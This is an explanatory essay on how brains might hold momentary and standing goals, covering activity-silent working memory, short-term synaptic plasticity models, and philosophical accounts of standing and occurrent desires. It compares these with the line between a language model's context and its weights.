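# Momentary and Standing Goals in Brains: Activity-Silent Working Memory, Complementary Learning Systems and the Context–Weight Line

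## Where a goal can be kept, and four ways to draw a line

A goal is something that a person or other agent aims to bring about. A cook who leaves the stove to fetch a lemon has a *momentary goal*, which she takes up for the occasion and drops once she has the lemon. The same cook may have wanted to open a restaurant for twenty years, and she still wants this while she sleeps or looks for lemons. This is a *standing goal*, an aim or want that an agent keeps over long periods, including when it is not acting on it.

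Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many AI agents, can get a goal in two ways. A user can type an instruction, such as to find the cheapest train to Lyon, which stays in force only while it remains in the text the model is processing. A developer can instead train the model to refuse certain requests whoever makes them, and that tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The boundary between what a model takes from its current input and what training stored in its weights is the *context–weight line*. Whether brains have anything like it is partly a question for neuroscience, because it concerns where and for how long brains store things, and partly one for philosophy, because philosophers disagree about what it is to have a want that has no effect at the moment.

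Direct evidence about where brains keep goals is scarce. In most of the relevant experiments, people or monkeys remember a picture, a place or the tilt of a line for a few seconds. A goal also has to guide the choice of actions, and keep doing so as circumstances change, so results about remembered items may not apply to goals.

### Neurons, firing and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses. A neuron collects input from thousands of others. When the total pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, the neuron *fires*, sending a pulse about a thousandth of a second long down a fibre to the cells it contacts. One neuron can carry information by how often it fires, and a group by which of its members fire, with one pattern for a light on the left of a screen and another for a light on the right.

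The junction between two neurons is a *synapse*. A pulse that reaches it usually releases a chemical, which raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. The size of that effect is the strength of the synapse. Strengths change with use. Some changes fade within seconds to minutes (*short-term synaptic plasticity*) and others last for hours or longer (*long-term synaptic plasticity*).

A brain can therefore keep information in the firing of its neurons or in the strength of the connections between them. Neurons that excite one another in a loop can keep firing after the event that started it, and this firing is called *delay activity* when it carries information about a cue that is no longer present. If the firing stops, the information is lost unless the firing has changed the synapses. A pattern of synaptic strengths can persist in a quiet network, but it has no effect until some input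 makes the cells fire again.

Three parts of the brain matter most for what follows. The *neocortex*, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles much of perception, language and planning, and comes to store much of a person's general knowledge. The *prefrontal cortex*, the part of the neocortex behind the forehead, helps keep behaviour in line with the rules and goals of the current task. The *hippocampus*, a curled structure deep in each temporal lobe, is needed to form memories of particular events.

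Researchers study what a brain holds by recording its activity. Electrodes in an animal's cortex record the firing of single cells. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage on the scalp. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which lags neural activity by some seconds. To find out what a person is remembering, researchers often use *decoding*, in which they train a classifier to tell from the recorded activity which item the person has in mind. If the classifier does better than chance, the recording contains information about the item, but this does not establish how the brain stores it. Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers (2020), in *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory*, point out that an item decoded from fMRI need not be held in persistent firing, since a change in synapses could also show up in the pattern of a network's spontaneous activity.

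### Weights, context and activations

Nearly all large language models are built on the transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the string and runs the model again. The string is the model's *context*, which includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied and whatever the model has already written.

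Each token enters as a list of numbers, a vector *x*. In every layer of the network, matrices of weights turn this vector into three others: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The layer then computes, for the token at position *i*, a mixture of the values at that position and all earlier ones:

output at *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. A token whose key fits the query gets a large share. An instruction near the top of a long document can therefore alter a word thousands of tokens later, because the later position's query matches the instruction's key and the instruction's value enters the result. Engineers call this operation attention, though it is only loosely related to human attention. Further weights then process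 the result before the next layer begins.

The matrices that produce *q*, *k* and *v* consist of weights, which are the same for every text the model processes. The vectors and the shares *a* are *activations*, which the model computes anew for each text. In training, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error, over an enormous number of examples. In ordinary use, training has stopped and the weights do not change. *In-context learning* is a change in behaviour that comes from the input alone, and *in-weight learning* is a change that comes from updating the weights.

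It is reasonable to compare firing with activations and lasting synaptic changes with weights. But a synapse that strengthens for ten seconds and then recovers has no obvious counterpart in a standard transformer, whose weights stay fixed during use. The nearest thing is probably the cache of keys and values that a running model keeps for the tokens it has already processed. The entry for an old instruction has little effect until a later query matches it, and the whole cache can be discarded when the conversation ends.

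### Wants that are not at work

In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman considered someone who wants cheese and goes to a shop that sells it, but doesn't buy any because the want doesn't come to mind there. It would be odd to say that the shopper had stopped wanting cheese, so Goldman distinguished *standing* wants from *occurrent* ones. An occurrent want is a mental event at a particular time. A standing want is a lasting disposition to have occurrent wants, and it leads a person to act only by producing one. The shopper had a standing want for cheese, but it did not produce an occurrent want in the shop. William Alston had drawn a similar contrast between latent and aroused wants in *Motives and Motivation* (1967).

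The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines a standing desire as one that plays no role in the person's psyche at the moment, and an occurrent desire as one that plays some role. In its examples, Nora desires tea, and as long as she does, she will probably be aware of the desire and feel its pull. Ben desires a new pair of skates for two or three months before he gets them, and for most of that time the desire is at the back of his mind. An occurrent desire need not determine what the person does. Someone who gets up and makes breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to stay in bed.

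"Standing" here means currently idle, whereas in "standing goal" it means kept for a long time. Idle goals are often long-lived, but how long a goal lasts and whether it is active now can vary separately. The cook's long-term goal of having a restaurant is active on the day she signs a lease, and her goal of fetching a lemon can go idle within half a minute of her forming it if the phone rings. Stokes and colleagues describe a speaker who gets a two-part question from the audience. While she answers the first part, she has to remember the second without letting it affect what she is saying. Her goal of answering the second part is both momentary and idle.

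Some philosophers deny that an idle desire is a desire at all. On their view, only occurrent desires are real, and a so-called standing desire is just a readiness to generate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends standing desires with the example of Nora, who notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter and is delighted. Her standing desires to know what tea is available to her and to try new kinds explain why she notices the tin and why it pleases her. One could say instead that the explanation is whatever underlies her readiness to desire tea, but calling that underlying thing a desire is truer to ordinary thinking. The reply has some force, but it shows only that something lasting in Nora helps cause her reaction, and that could be one thing or many.

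Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, goes further in a discussion of emotions that carries over fairly well to wants. Stout holds that a father who is "still angry" with his son while calmly thinking of something else is in the same state as when he is actively angry, and that this state is dormant at some times and active at others. On the usual view, the calm father is merely disposed to get into actual anger. Stout compares the state to a car engine's capacity to propel the car at 100 miles an hour. The capacity is dormant when the ignition is off, and the car shows it on an open road. If a brick wall blocks the car while the engine races and the wheels skid, the capacity is active although the car does not move, as with a person who rages inside and keeps a calm face. The engine's capacity is the same in all three situations.

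Stout also distinguishes being angry from being irascible. Irascibility is a second-order disposition, a readiness to become angry, and an irascible man may be angry with nobody at a given moment. The same distinction helps with language models. Training can leave a model with a particular aim that shows across conversations, or with a readiness to take up whatever aim the prompt supplies. When a model looks for trains to Lyon because a user asked it to, the readiness is in the weights and the aim is in the context. Asking only whether "the goal" is in the weights or in the context obscures this difference.

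### What makes a state occurrent

Philosophers often use the word "occurrent" without defining it. In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2017) identified two commonly assumed accounts of the term and rejected both.

The simpler account equates occurrent states with conscious ones. Alfred Mele, who discusses wants at length in *Motivation and Agency* (2003), objected that a desire can be active, helping to produce what a person does, while the person is unconscious of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a wish for a new inkstand that makes someone move clumsily and smash the old one without ever affecting their thoughts or feelings. Defenders of the conscious account can answer that desiring is like seeing red, a capacity that a person exercises only when it shows up in experience, and that something other than a desire causes the clumsy movement. The conscious account is in any case a poor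 guide for experiments on memory and goals, because a monkey cannot report what it is aware of and recordings of its neurons do not settle that question.

On the other common account, occurrent states are manifestations of dispositions, so an occurrent want relates to a standing want as shattering relates to fragility. Stout's engine against the wall is a difficulty for this account because the disposition is active but its usual manifestation is missing. Being active therefore cannot be the same as being manifested.

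Bartlett himself proposes that occurrent states are internally *active* states. An occurrent state is a process with salient fluctuations in its own neural properties, which a non-occurrent state lacks. In *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2017), Bartlett argues that this is a problem for functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief, a pain or a desire is the causal role it plays. A functional state, as philosophers usually conceive it, cannot be a process, so if experiences are processes, functionalists have to stop defining mental states by purely abstract causal roles.

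A rival account defines occurrence by a state's interactions rather than by activity within the state. On this account, a state is occurrent when it is *functionally engaged*, meaning it is causally interacting with other mental states or with the subpersonal processes that bring input in and send output out. One advantage is that functionalists can then explain occurrence by saying that a state has a causal role and is occurrent while it is enacting that role. Another is that the distinction is of interest to psychology, because it separates what a mind is doing from how it is made up.

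The two accounts agree about most of daily life but disagree about two kinds of case. In the first, a memory is held in altered synapses, without any firing, and is about to shape how the brain responds to the next picture. Under the internal test, the memory is not occurrent. Under the engagement test, it becomes occurrent as soon as the picture arrives and the altered synapses begin to shape the response. In the second, neurons fire steadily to preserve an item, but nothing else in the brain interacts with it. The item is occurrent under the internal test but not under the engagement test.

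Both cases are plausible. Stokes and colleagues argue that changed synapses are not inherently dormant, since they alter how a network responds to its next input, and that firing can preserve an item without letting it affect behaviour. Cells in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, hold a planned movement in a form that the motor cortex does not act on until the time comes. This is possible because changes in firing can cancel out. Suppose a downstream area adds up the firing of two neurons, measured from their usual rates. If both are two pulses above, the sum is 4 and the area responds. If one is two above and the other two below, the sum is 0 and the area does not respond, even though both neurons have departed from their usual rates and the pattern carries information.

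### Four candidate lines

Four boundaries in the brain are plausible counterparts of the context–weight line. Each has a fairly natural partner in a language model.

| Line | One side | The other side | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Firing | Synaptic strengths | Activations against weights |
| Duration | A trace that fades in seconds or minutes | A trace that lasts for days or years | One conversation against every conversation |
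| Learning system | Fast learning, from one exposure | Slow learning, from many | In-context against in-weight learning |
| Role | Guiding behaviour now | Kept for later | An instruction or trained tendency that shapes the present output against one that does not |

Most people first draw the medium line, which places momentary goals in firing and standing goals in synapses. Evidence of *activity-silent memory*, a memory that survives without any detectable firing that carries it, would count against this line if the memory served a passing purpose. So would evidence of a single aim that moved from firing into synapses and back while the person's purpose stayed the same. Such evidence is hard to get because it is difficult to show that firing is absent. Electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the cells, and a classifier may fail to find an item simply because the classifier is weak.

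Classifying goals by duration requires measuring how long they last, but no theory of how they are stored. However, some aims for a single occasion last a long time. A person's intention to return a library book next month ends when the book is returned, just as the cook's errand ends when it is done, yet it may outlast a passion for the saxophone. If brains keep such intentions in the same way as lifelong ambitions, a line based on duration puts the library book on the wrong side. A continuous range of goal lifetimes would also count against the line. The same problem arises with language models. A company may put the same instruction at the top of every customer conversation for a year, so the goal lasts a year without ever entering the weights.

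The learning-system line comes from the theory of *complementary learning systems*, in which a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning neocortex divide the work of memory. The line would be weaker if the neocortex could store something durably after one exposure, or if fast and slow learning turned out to be settings of a single process. As it stands, it also doesn't cover goals that nobody has to learn. The cook can remember the lemon by keeping it in mind, perhaps without either kind of learning.

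Stokes and colleagues give the clearest statement of the role line. They call an item in *working memory*, the small store that keeps information available for current use over seconds, *active* if it is guiding behaviour now and *latent* if the brain is keeping it for later. The definition does not refer to firing or synapses. They also require the two states to differ in quality and not just in strength, because a latent item has to be as durable as an active one. An EEG experiment by Muhle-Karbe and colleagues provides respectable supporting evidence. People remembered two items, and a cue on each trial told them which one to compare with a test picture. The researchers could decode both items, but stronger decoding went with a faster answer on that trial only for the cued item. Decoding of the uncued item was related to how well people remembered it on trials when it was cued, so its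 brain signal was not just a residue.

Some results bear more directly on goals. Several groups have given people a new rule linking pictures to responses, then an unrelated task before they could use the rule. The unused rule affected how people handled pictures in the unrelated task, and González-García and colleagues found this effect only when a cue had marked the rule as relevant.

Evidence that a latent item still influences behaviour, or differs from an active item only in degree, would count against the role line. There are signs of both. Some experiments find that two remembered items can steer attention at the same time. Schneegans and Bays have modelled latent items as the same firing patterns as active ones, at a lower strength that can rise again. The role line has a further problem if Stout's picture is right for wants. Any goal, whether the restaurant or the lemon, would then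 cross the line many times a day, so role would separate phases of a single goal rather than momentary goals from standing ones.

In a transformer, the role line cuts across the context–weight line. A prompt may include an instruction to give customers a certain address if they ask for a refund. Until someone asks, the instruction is in the context but has little or no effect on the output. A trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is likewise idle in a conversation about gardening. One can test for role by deleting the instruction or altering the habit and checking whether the model's next output changes. "Engaged" has to mean more than "involved in the computation", since an ordinary transformer uses almost all its weights for every token.

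### What would make a line principled

A line between momentary and standing goals can be arbitrary. One could call a goal momentary if it lasts less than an hour, but choosing an hour over forty minutes would have no further implications. A principled line has to meet three conditions, and a candidate may meet one and fail another.

The line should be sharp, or at least the cases should fall into two groups with few in between. For example, suppose the line is drawn by duration, and the strength of a memory trace decays as *s*(*t*) = *s*₀ e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is its time constant. After 3*τ* only 5 per cent is left, so a trace with a *τ* of two seconds has nearly gone after six seconds, and one with a *τ* of ten days has nearly gone after a month. If the brain has only these two kinds of trace, a plot of memory against the logarithm of time will drop, stay flat for a long stretch and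 drop again, and the flat stretch is the natural place for the line. If time constants take every value from a second to a decade, the plot will slope down smoothly, and any cut-off is a convention.

Several properties should also change together across the line. When water freezes, its density, heat capacity and ability to hold a shape all change at once, so the boundary between ice and water is more than a chosen temperature. The context–weight line meets this criterion in most deployed models. Information in the weights lasts across conversations, affects every user, takes a training run to change and is hard to read, while information in the context is confined to one conversation, can be changed by typing and is in plain text. In the brain, the question is whether medium, duration, learning system and role also change together. If firing went with short duration, quick learning and present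 use, and synapses with the opposites, all four properties would mark the same line. Otherwise, the brain may have several partial boundaries instead of a single line.

The last condition is that the line should explain behaviour. Knowing which side a goal is on should tell an observer something new, such as whether the person will resume it after a distraction or how quickly she can give it up when told to. But not every change in behaviour means that a goal has crossed the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire describes someone whose readiness to help a child called Cecilia rises and falls with his mood and tiredness, while how much he wants her to do well stays the same. Only the desire's ability to affect his actions changes, so the line shouldn't sort goals by how vigorously a person pursues them at a given moment.

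### What a finding about brains can show about a machine

A brain can show that something is possible. If a monkey holds an aim for ten seconds with no neural firing that encodes it, then the general claim that momentary goals need continuous activity is false, for machines as well as monkeys. A brain can also suggest where and how to look for goals in a machine. Decoding works on a transformer's activations as it does on recordings from cortex, with the advantage that an engineer can record every activation and repeat the run exactly.

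Evidence from brains cannot show that a given AI system has the same arrangement. Cortex and transformers differ in their parts and in how they learn, and two systems that behave alike may store things differently. The context–weight line also depends partly on engineering practice. Developers usually stop changing the weights before they release a model, but a transformer that kept training while in use would blur the line without any change to its basic design.

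How far a finding about brains applies to machines also depends on what a goal is. Functionalism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Functionalism") allows very different materials to realise the same mental state. The identity theory, which takes mental states to be brain states, seems to imply that a creature whose brain is unlike ours cannot share our desires, however similar its behaviour, though some philosophers think the theory is less restrictive. On a functionalist view, the role line applies most readily to machines, since it does not refer to neurons, and the medium line applies least readily.

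Theories of desire also differ on whether it matters where a goal is kept. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, so the location of the disposition makes no difference. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Taken literally, that would make it doubtful whether a model with fixed weights has any desires while people are using it, whatever its prompt contains, unless something in its context amounts to learning from reward.

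## A model in which synapses hold a memory for seconds

The medium line, between firing and synapses, is in doubt if silent neurons can keep a passing memory in their synapses. In 2008, Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks published a theory in *Science* of how this could happen, in enough detail to simulate. The theory covers items a person already knows, such as a familiar word or picture, and does not address goals. It is still the clearest account of a fading trace in synapses and of how that trace depends on lasting connections.

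### From a cue to a silent trace

In this model, earlier learning has sorted the neurons in a patch of prefrontal cortex into groups, one for each familiar item, with strong connections within each group. When a person sees an apple, the apple group fires for a fraction of a second. Each pulse that reaches the end of a nerve fibre lets calcium into the terminal there, and the calcium makes the terminal release transmitter, the chemical that acts on the next cell. This uses up some of the terminal's stock, so the next pulse has less to release (*depression*). Some of the calcium also lingers and makes the next pulse release a larger share of what is left (*facilitation*). The terminal restocks within a few tenths of a second, but facilitation takes a second or more to fade. So for a short while after the apple has gone, the apple group has stronger synapses than the other groups, even though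 its neurons have returned to their earlier slow, irregular firing.

The memory comes back when another part of the brain sends the same extra input, unrelated to apples, to every group in the patch. In the apple group, each pulse now releases more transmitter than usual, so a few extra pulses trigger more in the other members, and the activity builds until the whole group fires together. In the other groups, the extra activity dies away.

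The theory uses equations for synapses that Tsodyks, Markram and colleagues had developed in the 1990s. Each group has two changing quantities:

d*u*/d*t* = (*U* − *u*)/τF + *U*(1 − *u*)*r*

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)/τD − *u* *x* *r*

Here *u* is the fraction of the available transmitter that a pulse releases, *x* is the fraction of the full stock that is available, and *r* is the group's firing rate in pulses per second. *U* is the value of *u* in a rested synapse. The time constants τF and τD set how fast facilitation and depression wear off. The first term in each equation is the return to rest, and the second is the effect of firing. Each pulse moves *u* a fraction *U* of the way towards 1 and removes a fraction *u* of the available transmitter. The product *u* *x* is therefore the fraction of the full stock that a pulse releases.

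Take *U* = 0.3, τF = 1.5 seconds and τD = 0.3 seconds. If a cue makes the group fire 20 pulses per second for a quarter of a second, *u* climbs from 0.3 to about 0.8 and *x* falls from 1 to about 0.2. Once the firing stops, *r* is zero (ignoring the slow background firing) and both quantities drift back:

*u*(*t*) = 0.3 + 0.5 e^(−*t*/1.5)

*x*(*t*) = 1 − 0.8 e^(−*t*/0.3)

Whether the group can be reactivated also depends on *A*, the average strength of the connections inside the group, which earlier learning has fixed. Extra firing feeds back through these connections and grows if *A* *u* *x* *g* is greater than 1, where *g* is the extra firing per unit of a small extra input. Background input raises *g* from near 0 in a weakly driven group to near 1 in a strongly driven one. With *A* = 6, a burst starts once *g* exceeds 1/(6 *u* *x*). This condition leaves out the inhibitory neurons and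 treats *u* and *x* as fixed while the burst starts.

| Time since the cue ended | *u* | *x* | *u* *x* | *g* needed to ignite the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cue | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0 s | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | over 1, so it cannot ignite |
| 0.3 s | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 s | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 3 s | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 8 s | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

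Immediately after the cue, the synapses are weaker than they were at rest because the stock is low. They pass their resting strength within about a tenth of a second and stay above it for several seconds. An input that brings every group to a *g* of 0.4 at 1.5 seconds will revive only the apple group. By 8 seconds the apple group needs a *g* of 0.55 and an unmarked group needs 0.56, a difference too small for any realistic input to revive one without the other.

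### Three regimes

The group's behavior between the cue and the recall depends on the level of background input. If the input is low, the group stays quiet and *u* decays as in the table. In this activity-silent regime, the memory lasts only as long as the facilitation.

At a higher level of background input, the group fires without any prompting. It produces one brief synchronised burst, uses up its transmitter and falls silent. The transmitter recovers long before the facilitation has faded, so the group fires again, and each burst pushes *u* back up. These repeated bursts can maintain the memory for as long as the background input lasts. Several groups can share the patch, taking turns to fire because a common pool of inhibitory neurons stops them from firing at the same moment. If the input is higher still, the marked group fires continuously, as in older theories of working memory. The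 same circuit can therefore produce either silent storage or persistent firing, depending on its background input.

These regimes do not depend on simplifying a group to its average rate. *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory* (2020) uses equations that exactly reproduce the overall behaviour of a network of varied spiking neurons, and this network also keeps items by either periodic reactivation or persistent firing. The groups compete even when there are only two items.

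Near the boundary, it is less clear whether a silent network will start up again. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) examines whether the state of the synapses at a single moment is enough to determine what the network will do next. In the simplified calculation above it is not, because the background input also matters.

Stokes (2015), in *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*, stresses the energy that silent storage would save. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Pulses are estimated to account for 47 per cent of the energy the brain uses for signalling, and their effects on receiving cells for 34 per cent. Stokes concedes that a persistent code confined to very few cells might also use little energy, so this argument is suggestive at best. A quiet group also sends nothing to the rest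 of the brain, so it can keep an item without disturbing other activity there. A network that stores memories as stable firing patterns needs a separate pattern for every combination of items it might have to hold. That comes to 1,820 patterns for sets of four out of 16 items, whereas a network in the synaptic theory needs only the 16 groups.

### Augmentation, order and timing

The 2008 model has a silent period of about a second, roughly the time constant of facilitation in prefrontal synapses. In some experiments people recover an item that has been out of attention for around ten seconds, and the table shows why facilitation cannot account for that. The model also keeps no record of order. Once several groups have been firing in turn for a second or two, their synapses settle into the same state, so nothing in the network distinguishes the first item from the last. Yet people can repeat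 a short new list in order straight away, and can tap back an irregular rhythm after hearing it once.

Mongillo and Tsodyks addressed both problems in 2025 by adding *augmentation*, a form of short-term strengthening that builds up more slowly than facilitation and lasts much longer. In the equations, *A* is no longer constant. It rises slightly whenever the group fires, then decays towards its old value with a time constant of 20 seconds. After 8 seconds of silence, e^(−8/20), or 67 per cent, of the increase remains, compared with 0.5 per cent for facilitation. Suppose that repeated bursts have raised *A* from 6 to 7.2. Eight seconds later it is about 6.8, and the group ignites at a *g* of 0.49 while an unmarked group still needs 0.56, a difference that an input could exploit.

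In their simulation of a two-item task, the authors lowered the input to one group of neurons for 8 seconds, as if attention had moved to the other item. The group stopped bursting, and started again when they restored the input. During the silence, its augmentation was the only record of the item. The 20-second time constant is somewhat generous, since the authors estimate about 10 seconds for prefrontal synapses. At 10 seconds, 45 per cent of the augmentation would remain after the silence, still much more than facilitation alone would leave.

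The model needs almost nothing extra to store the order of items. Each burst adds a small step of augmentation, and very little of it decays before the next burst. An item held for four seconds has gone through more bursts than one held for two, so its connections are stronger, and the level of augmentation indicates roughly how long ago the item arrived. A second network replays the list. It receives the bursts and a background input that rises until the first item crosses the threshold. The other items cross later, as their own augmentation catches up. Augmentation grows at about the same pace for every item, so the list replays with roughly its original timing.

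The network can also replay the list about ten times faster. If the background input drops for about three seconds, the bursts stop and facilitation and depression return to rest, but augmentation hardly changes. A strong input then activates the groups one after another, starting with the most augmented.

Grover and Heintschel note in *Temporal Information* (2026) that the model is conceptual and does not rest on particular recordings. It predicts that a drug or mutation that blocked only augmentation should impair memory for order and timing but spare memory for the items. Some behavioural evidence already supports the model. People make more order errors when a list comes faster, which fits the model because fast lists leave too little time for bursts between items. The model works only in the middle regime, however, because a silent group gets no bursts and so builds up no gradient, while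 continuous firing quickly drives augmentation to its ceiling.

Augmentation also changes the explanation for working memory's small capacity. If a silent item needs refreshing every ten seconds, and a refresh takes a tenth of a second, a network could in principle hold 100 items, but people hold about four. Mongillo and Tsodyks suggest that the limit may come from retrieving items, because the control input can't cleanly select one silent group among many.

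### A mark that needs the lasting weights

In the equations, the current that a group sends itself is *A* *u* *x* *r*. The mark multiplies *A*, so if *A* were zero, no amount of facilitation would bring the memory back.

A neuron in the apple group might have a connection of strength 1 to another member and a connection of strength 0.1 to a cell in another group. At rest, with *u* = 0.3, their effects are 0.3 and 0.03. A second and a half after the cue, with *u* = 0.48, they are 0.48 and 0.048. Both have grown by 60 per cent, because facilitation happens at the sending end and affects all of a neuron's outgoing synapses alike. The first connection is still ten times as strong as the second. This ratio, which comes from earlier learning, makes the apple neurons a group.

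The momentary content is therefore something like a pointer. In a network with 16 groups, marking one group stores log₂ 16 = 4 bits, enough to identify which of the 16 items a person saw. The lasting connections store what an apple looks like and which cells must fire together to represent it. An experimenter who could measure *u* at every synapse would know which cells had been active, but would need the weights, or earlier observations of the cells responding to an apple, to know what they stood for. The same is true with augmentation, which also scales existing connections. Stokes similarly describes long-term plasticity as setting a baseline pattern of connections, which short-term changes temporarily move the network away from.

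This limits how well the theory can explain goals, because a goal is often a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose a person has to remember a red circle and a blue square. The network can mark its groups for red, blue, circle and square, but it would mark the same four groups for a red square and a blue circle, so facilitation can't distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises when the cook has to get a lemon from the neighbour and return a bowl to the shop. A network could avoid this by having a dedicated group for each combination in advance, but few people already have groups for those errands.

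The alternative is *associative* or *Hebbian* plasticity, in which a connection strengthens only when the cells at both ends are active. Facilitation and augmentation depend on *r*ⱼ, the rate of the sending cell, whereas a simple Hebbian rule changes the weight *w*ᵢⱼ in proportion to *r*ᵢ *r*ⱼ, the product of the two cells' rates. If cells for red and circle fire together, the connections between them strengthen while those between red and square do not, so the network forms a new link between red and circle within a second.

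Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, built a network on this principle. It had 5,760 excitatory cells, with no groups of cells assigned to the items in advance. They showed it 12 patterns for a second each, with pauses between them. A fast Hebbian rule linked cells that fired together, using a record of past activity that faded with a time constant of 5 seconds. Afterwards the network spontaneously reactivated five to eight of the patterns. It recalled early and late patterns best, as people do with word lists. Patterns from the middle of the list came back unprompted only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, but about 80 per cent of the time if the researchers stimulated half of the pattern. When the researchers lowered the background input during the list, so that patterns could not reactivate between presentations, the network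 freely recalled only the last five.

It is unclear whether real synapses can do this fast enough. Mongillo and Tsodyks prefer non-associative plasticity because they know of no evidence that lasting associative plasticity can start and take effect within a few seconds. Fiebig and Lansner rely on a different form, short-term potentiation, which a single brief burst can induce. In one experiment it decayed with a fast time constant of about 1.6 minutes and a slow one of about 19 minutes. In another it lasted six hours when few or no pulses passed through the synapse, which suggests that it decays more with use than with time. Much of the work on short-term potentiation has used slices of rat hippocampus, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to prefrontal cortex.

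*Associative synaptic plasticity creates dynamic persistent activity* (Wakhloo, Clark and Abbott, 2025) extends a model from *Theory of coupled neuronal-synaptic dynamics* (Clark and Abbott, 2023), in which Hebbian changes continually push a network's weights away from a fixed random baseline. If a rhythmic input drives the network and then stops, the neurons go on oscillating at a related frequency for far longer than any single weight change would last, because the firing renews the weight changes and the weight changes sustain the firing. This memory is not silent, since it depends on continued firing, and Wakhloo and colleagues do not use it to bind items together. The network needs no earlier experience of the input, but it still depends on the fixed connections. The effect appears only when the activity reflects both the input and the random baseline, and it disappears if the input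 is strong enough to overwhelm the baseline's effect.

Several of these processes probably operate at once. Fiebig and Lansner say that facilitation and augmentation may work alongside their Hebbian rule. In *Synergistic short-term synaptic plasticity mechanisms for working memory* (2025), Fiebig, Chrysanthidis and colleagues study what the mechanisms can do in combination.

*Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) simulates an agent that has to plan several steps towards a goal after a delay. The agent uses a reservoir, a network in which training adjusts only the readout and leaves the internal connections at their starting values. With short-term plasticity added, the network's states for different goals stayed distinct during the delay, and its preparation of the first action became sharper as the signal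 to move approached. The network kept firing throughout, so the synapses helped maintain an active goal rather than storing it in place of the firing. The experimenters supplied the goals, so the simulation does not show where goals come from.

### What physiologists have measured, and where

The evidence for facilitation in prefrontal cortex comes from rodents. Hempel and colleagues reported in 2000 that excitatory synapses in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats show facilitation and augmentation as well as depression. Based on these and later recordings, Mongillo and Tsodyks set the resting release fraction at about 0.2 and the time constants at about 1 second for facilitation and 0.1 seconds for depression. However, most studies of local excitatory connections in the neocortex have looked at layer 5, a deeper layer, where these connections tend to depress.

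Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation*, studied layers 2 and 3 of rat medial prefrontal cortex. They used light to trigger trains of 20 pulses in some cells and recorded the response in others. At rates up to 20 pulses per second, the response roughly doubled and stayed up for several seconds. At 40 per second, it first collapsed and then rose above its starting level. When a second burst came soon after the first, it began with a response more than twice the normal size, so the strengthening had lasted after the firing stopped.

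This is the behaviour that the theory needs, but its cause seems to differ from the one in the 2008 account. Transmitter comes in packets called vesicles, and a terminal has only a few sites where a vesicle can sit ready for release. Shin and colleagues estimated about five sites per connection. At rest, only some 30 per cent of them held a vesicle, and a pulse released nearly every vesicle that was ready, so calcium could hardly raise the odds of release. Repeated firing instead filled more of the sites, up to about 60 per cent, and the number of vesicles released per pulse rose from roughly 1.6 to 3.2. This means that *u* was already close to its ceiling, while the stock of ready vesicles rose above its resting level, which the equations do not allow *x* to do. The equations are still a useful summary of how transmission changes over time, but *u* and *x* do not literally describe what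 happens in the terminal.

Shin and colleagues also reduced the calcium-sensing protein synaptotagmin 7 in these cells, and both facilitation and augmentation vanished. They then trained rats to expect a shock some time after a tone ended. Rats with less of the protein froze normally during training but froze less than the 10 control animals when they heard the tone the next day. Their movement and anxiety were normal. A rat has to remember the tone through the gap to learn the link, so the result is consistent with the theory. But a test on the following day also depends on long-term memory, and the researchers did not examine what the rats held in mind during the gap.

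Other recent work concerns Munc13-1, a protein that prepares vesicles for release. According to *Munc13-1 couples DAG and Ca2+ signaling to dynamic vesicle priming*, proteins of this family are essential for maintaining a supply of release-ready vesicles at every conventional mammalian synapse tested. López Murcia and colleagues (2026), in *Ca2+-phospholipid–dependent regulation of Munc13-1 is essential for post-tetanic potentiation*, bred mice whose Munc13-1 could not respond to one or the other of two calcium signals. Their synapses lost much of their facilitation and much of their *post-tetanic potentiation*, the strengthening that follows an intense burst of activity. In an eight-arm maze, mice with one of the mutations kept returning to arms where they had already taken the reward, according to Neuroscience News' *Mapping the Short-Term Plasticity of Working Memory*. The synapses studied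 were those of the mossy fibres in the hippocampus, not the cortex. Because the mutation was genetic and not confined to these synapses, it isn't possible to say which synapses caused the errors.

There is little direct evidence in primates. To see a synapse change strength during a task, experimenters have to record from two connected neurons, and Stokes notes that only 1 to 2 per cent of recorded pairs show a measurable connection. Researchers have recorded enough pairs in rats to show that effective connections change during a maze memory task, but in monkeys they have mostly had to infer the state of the synapses from firing.

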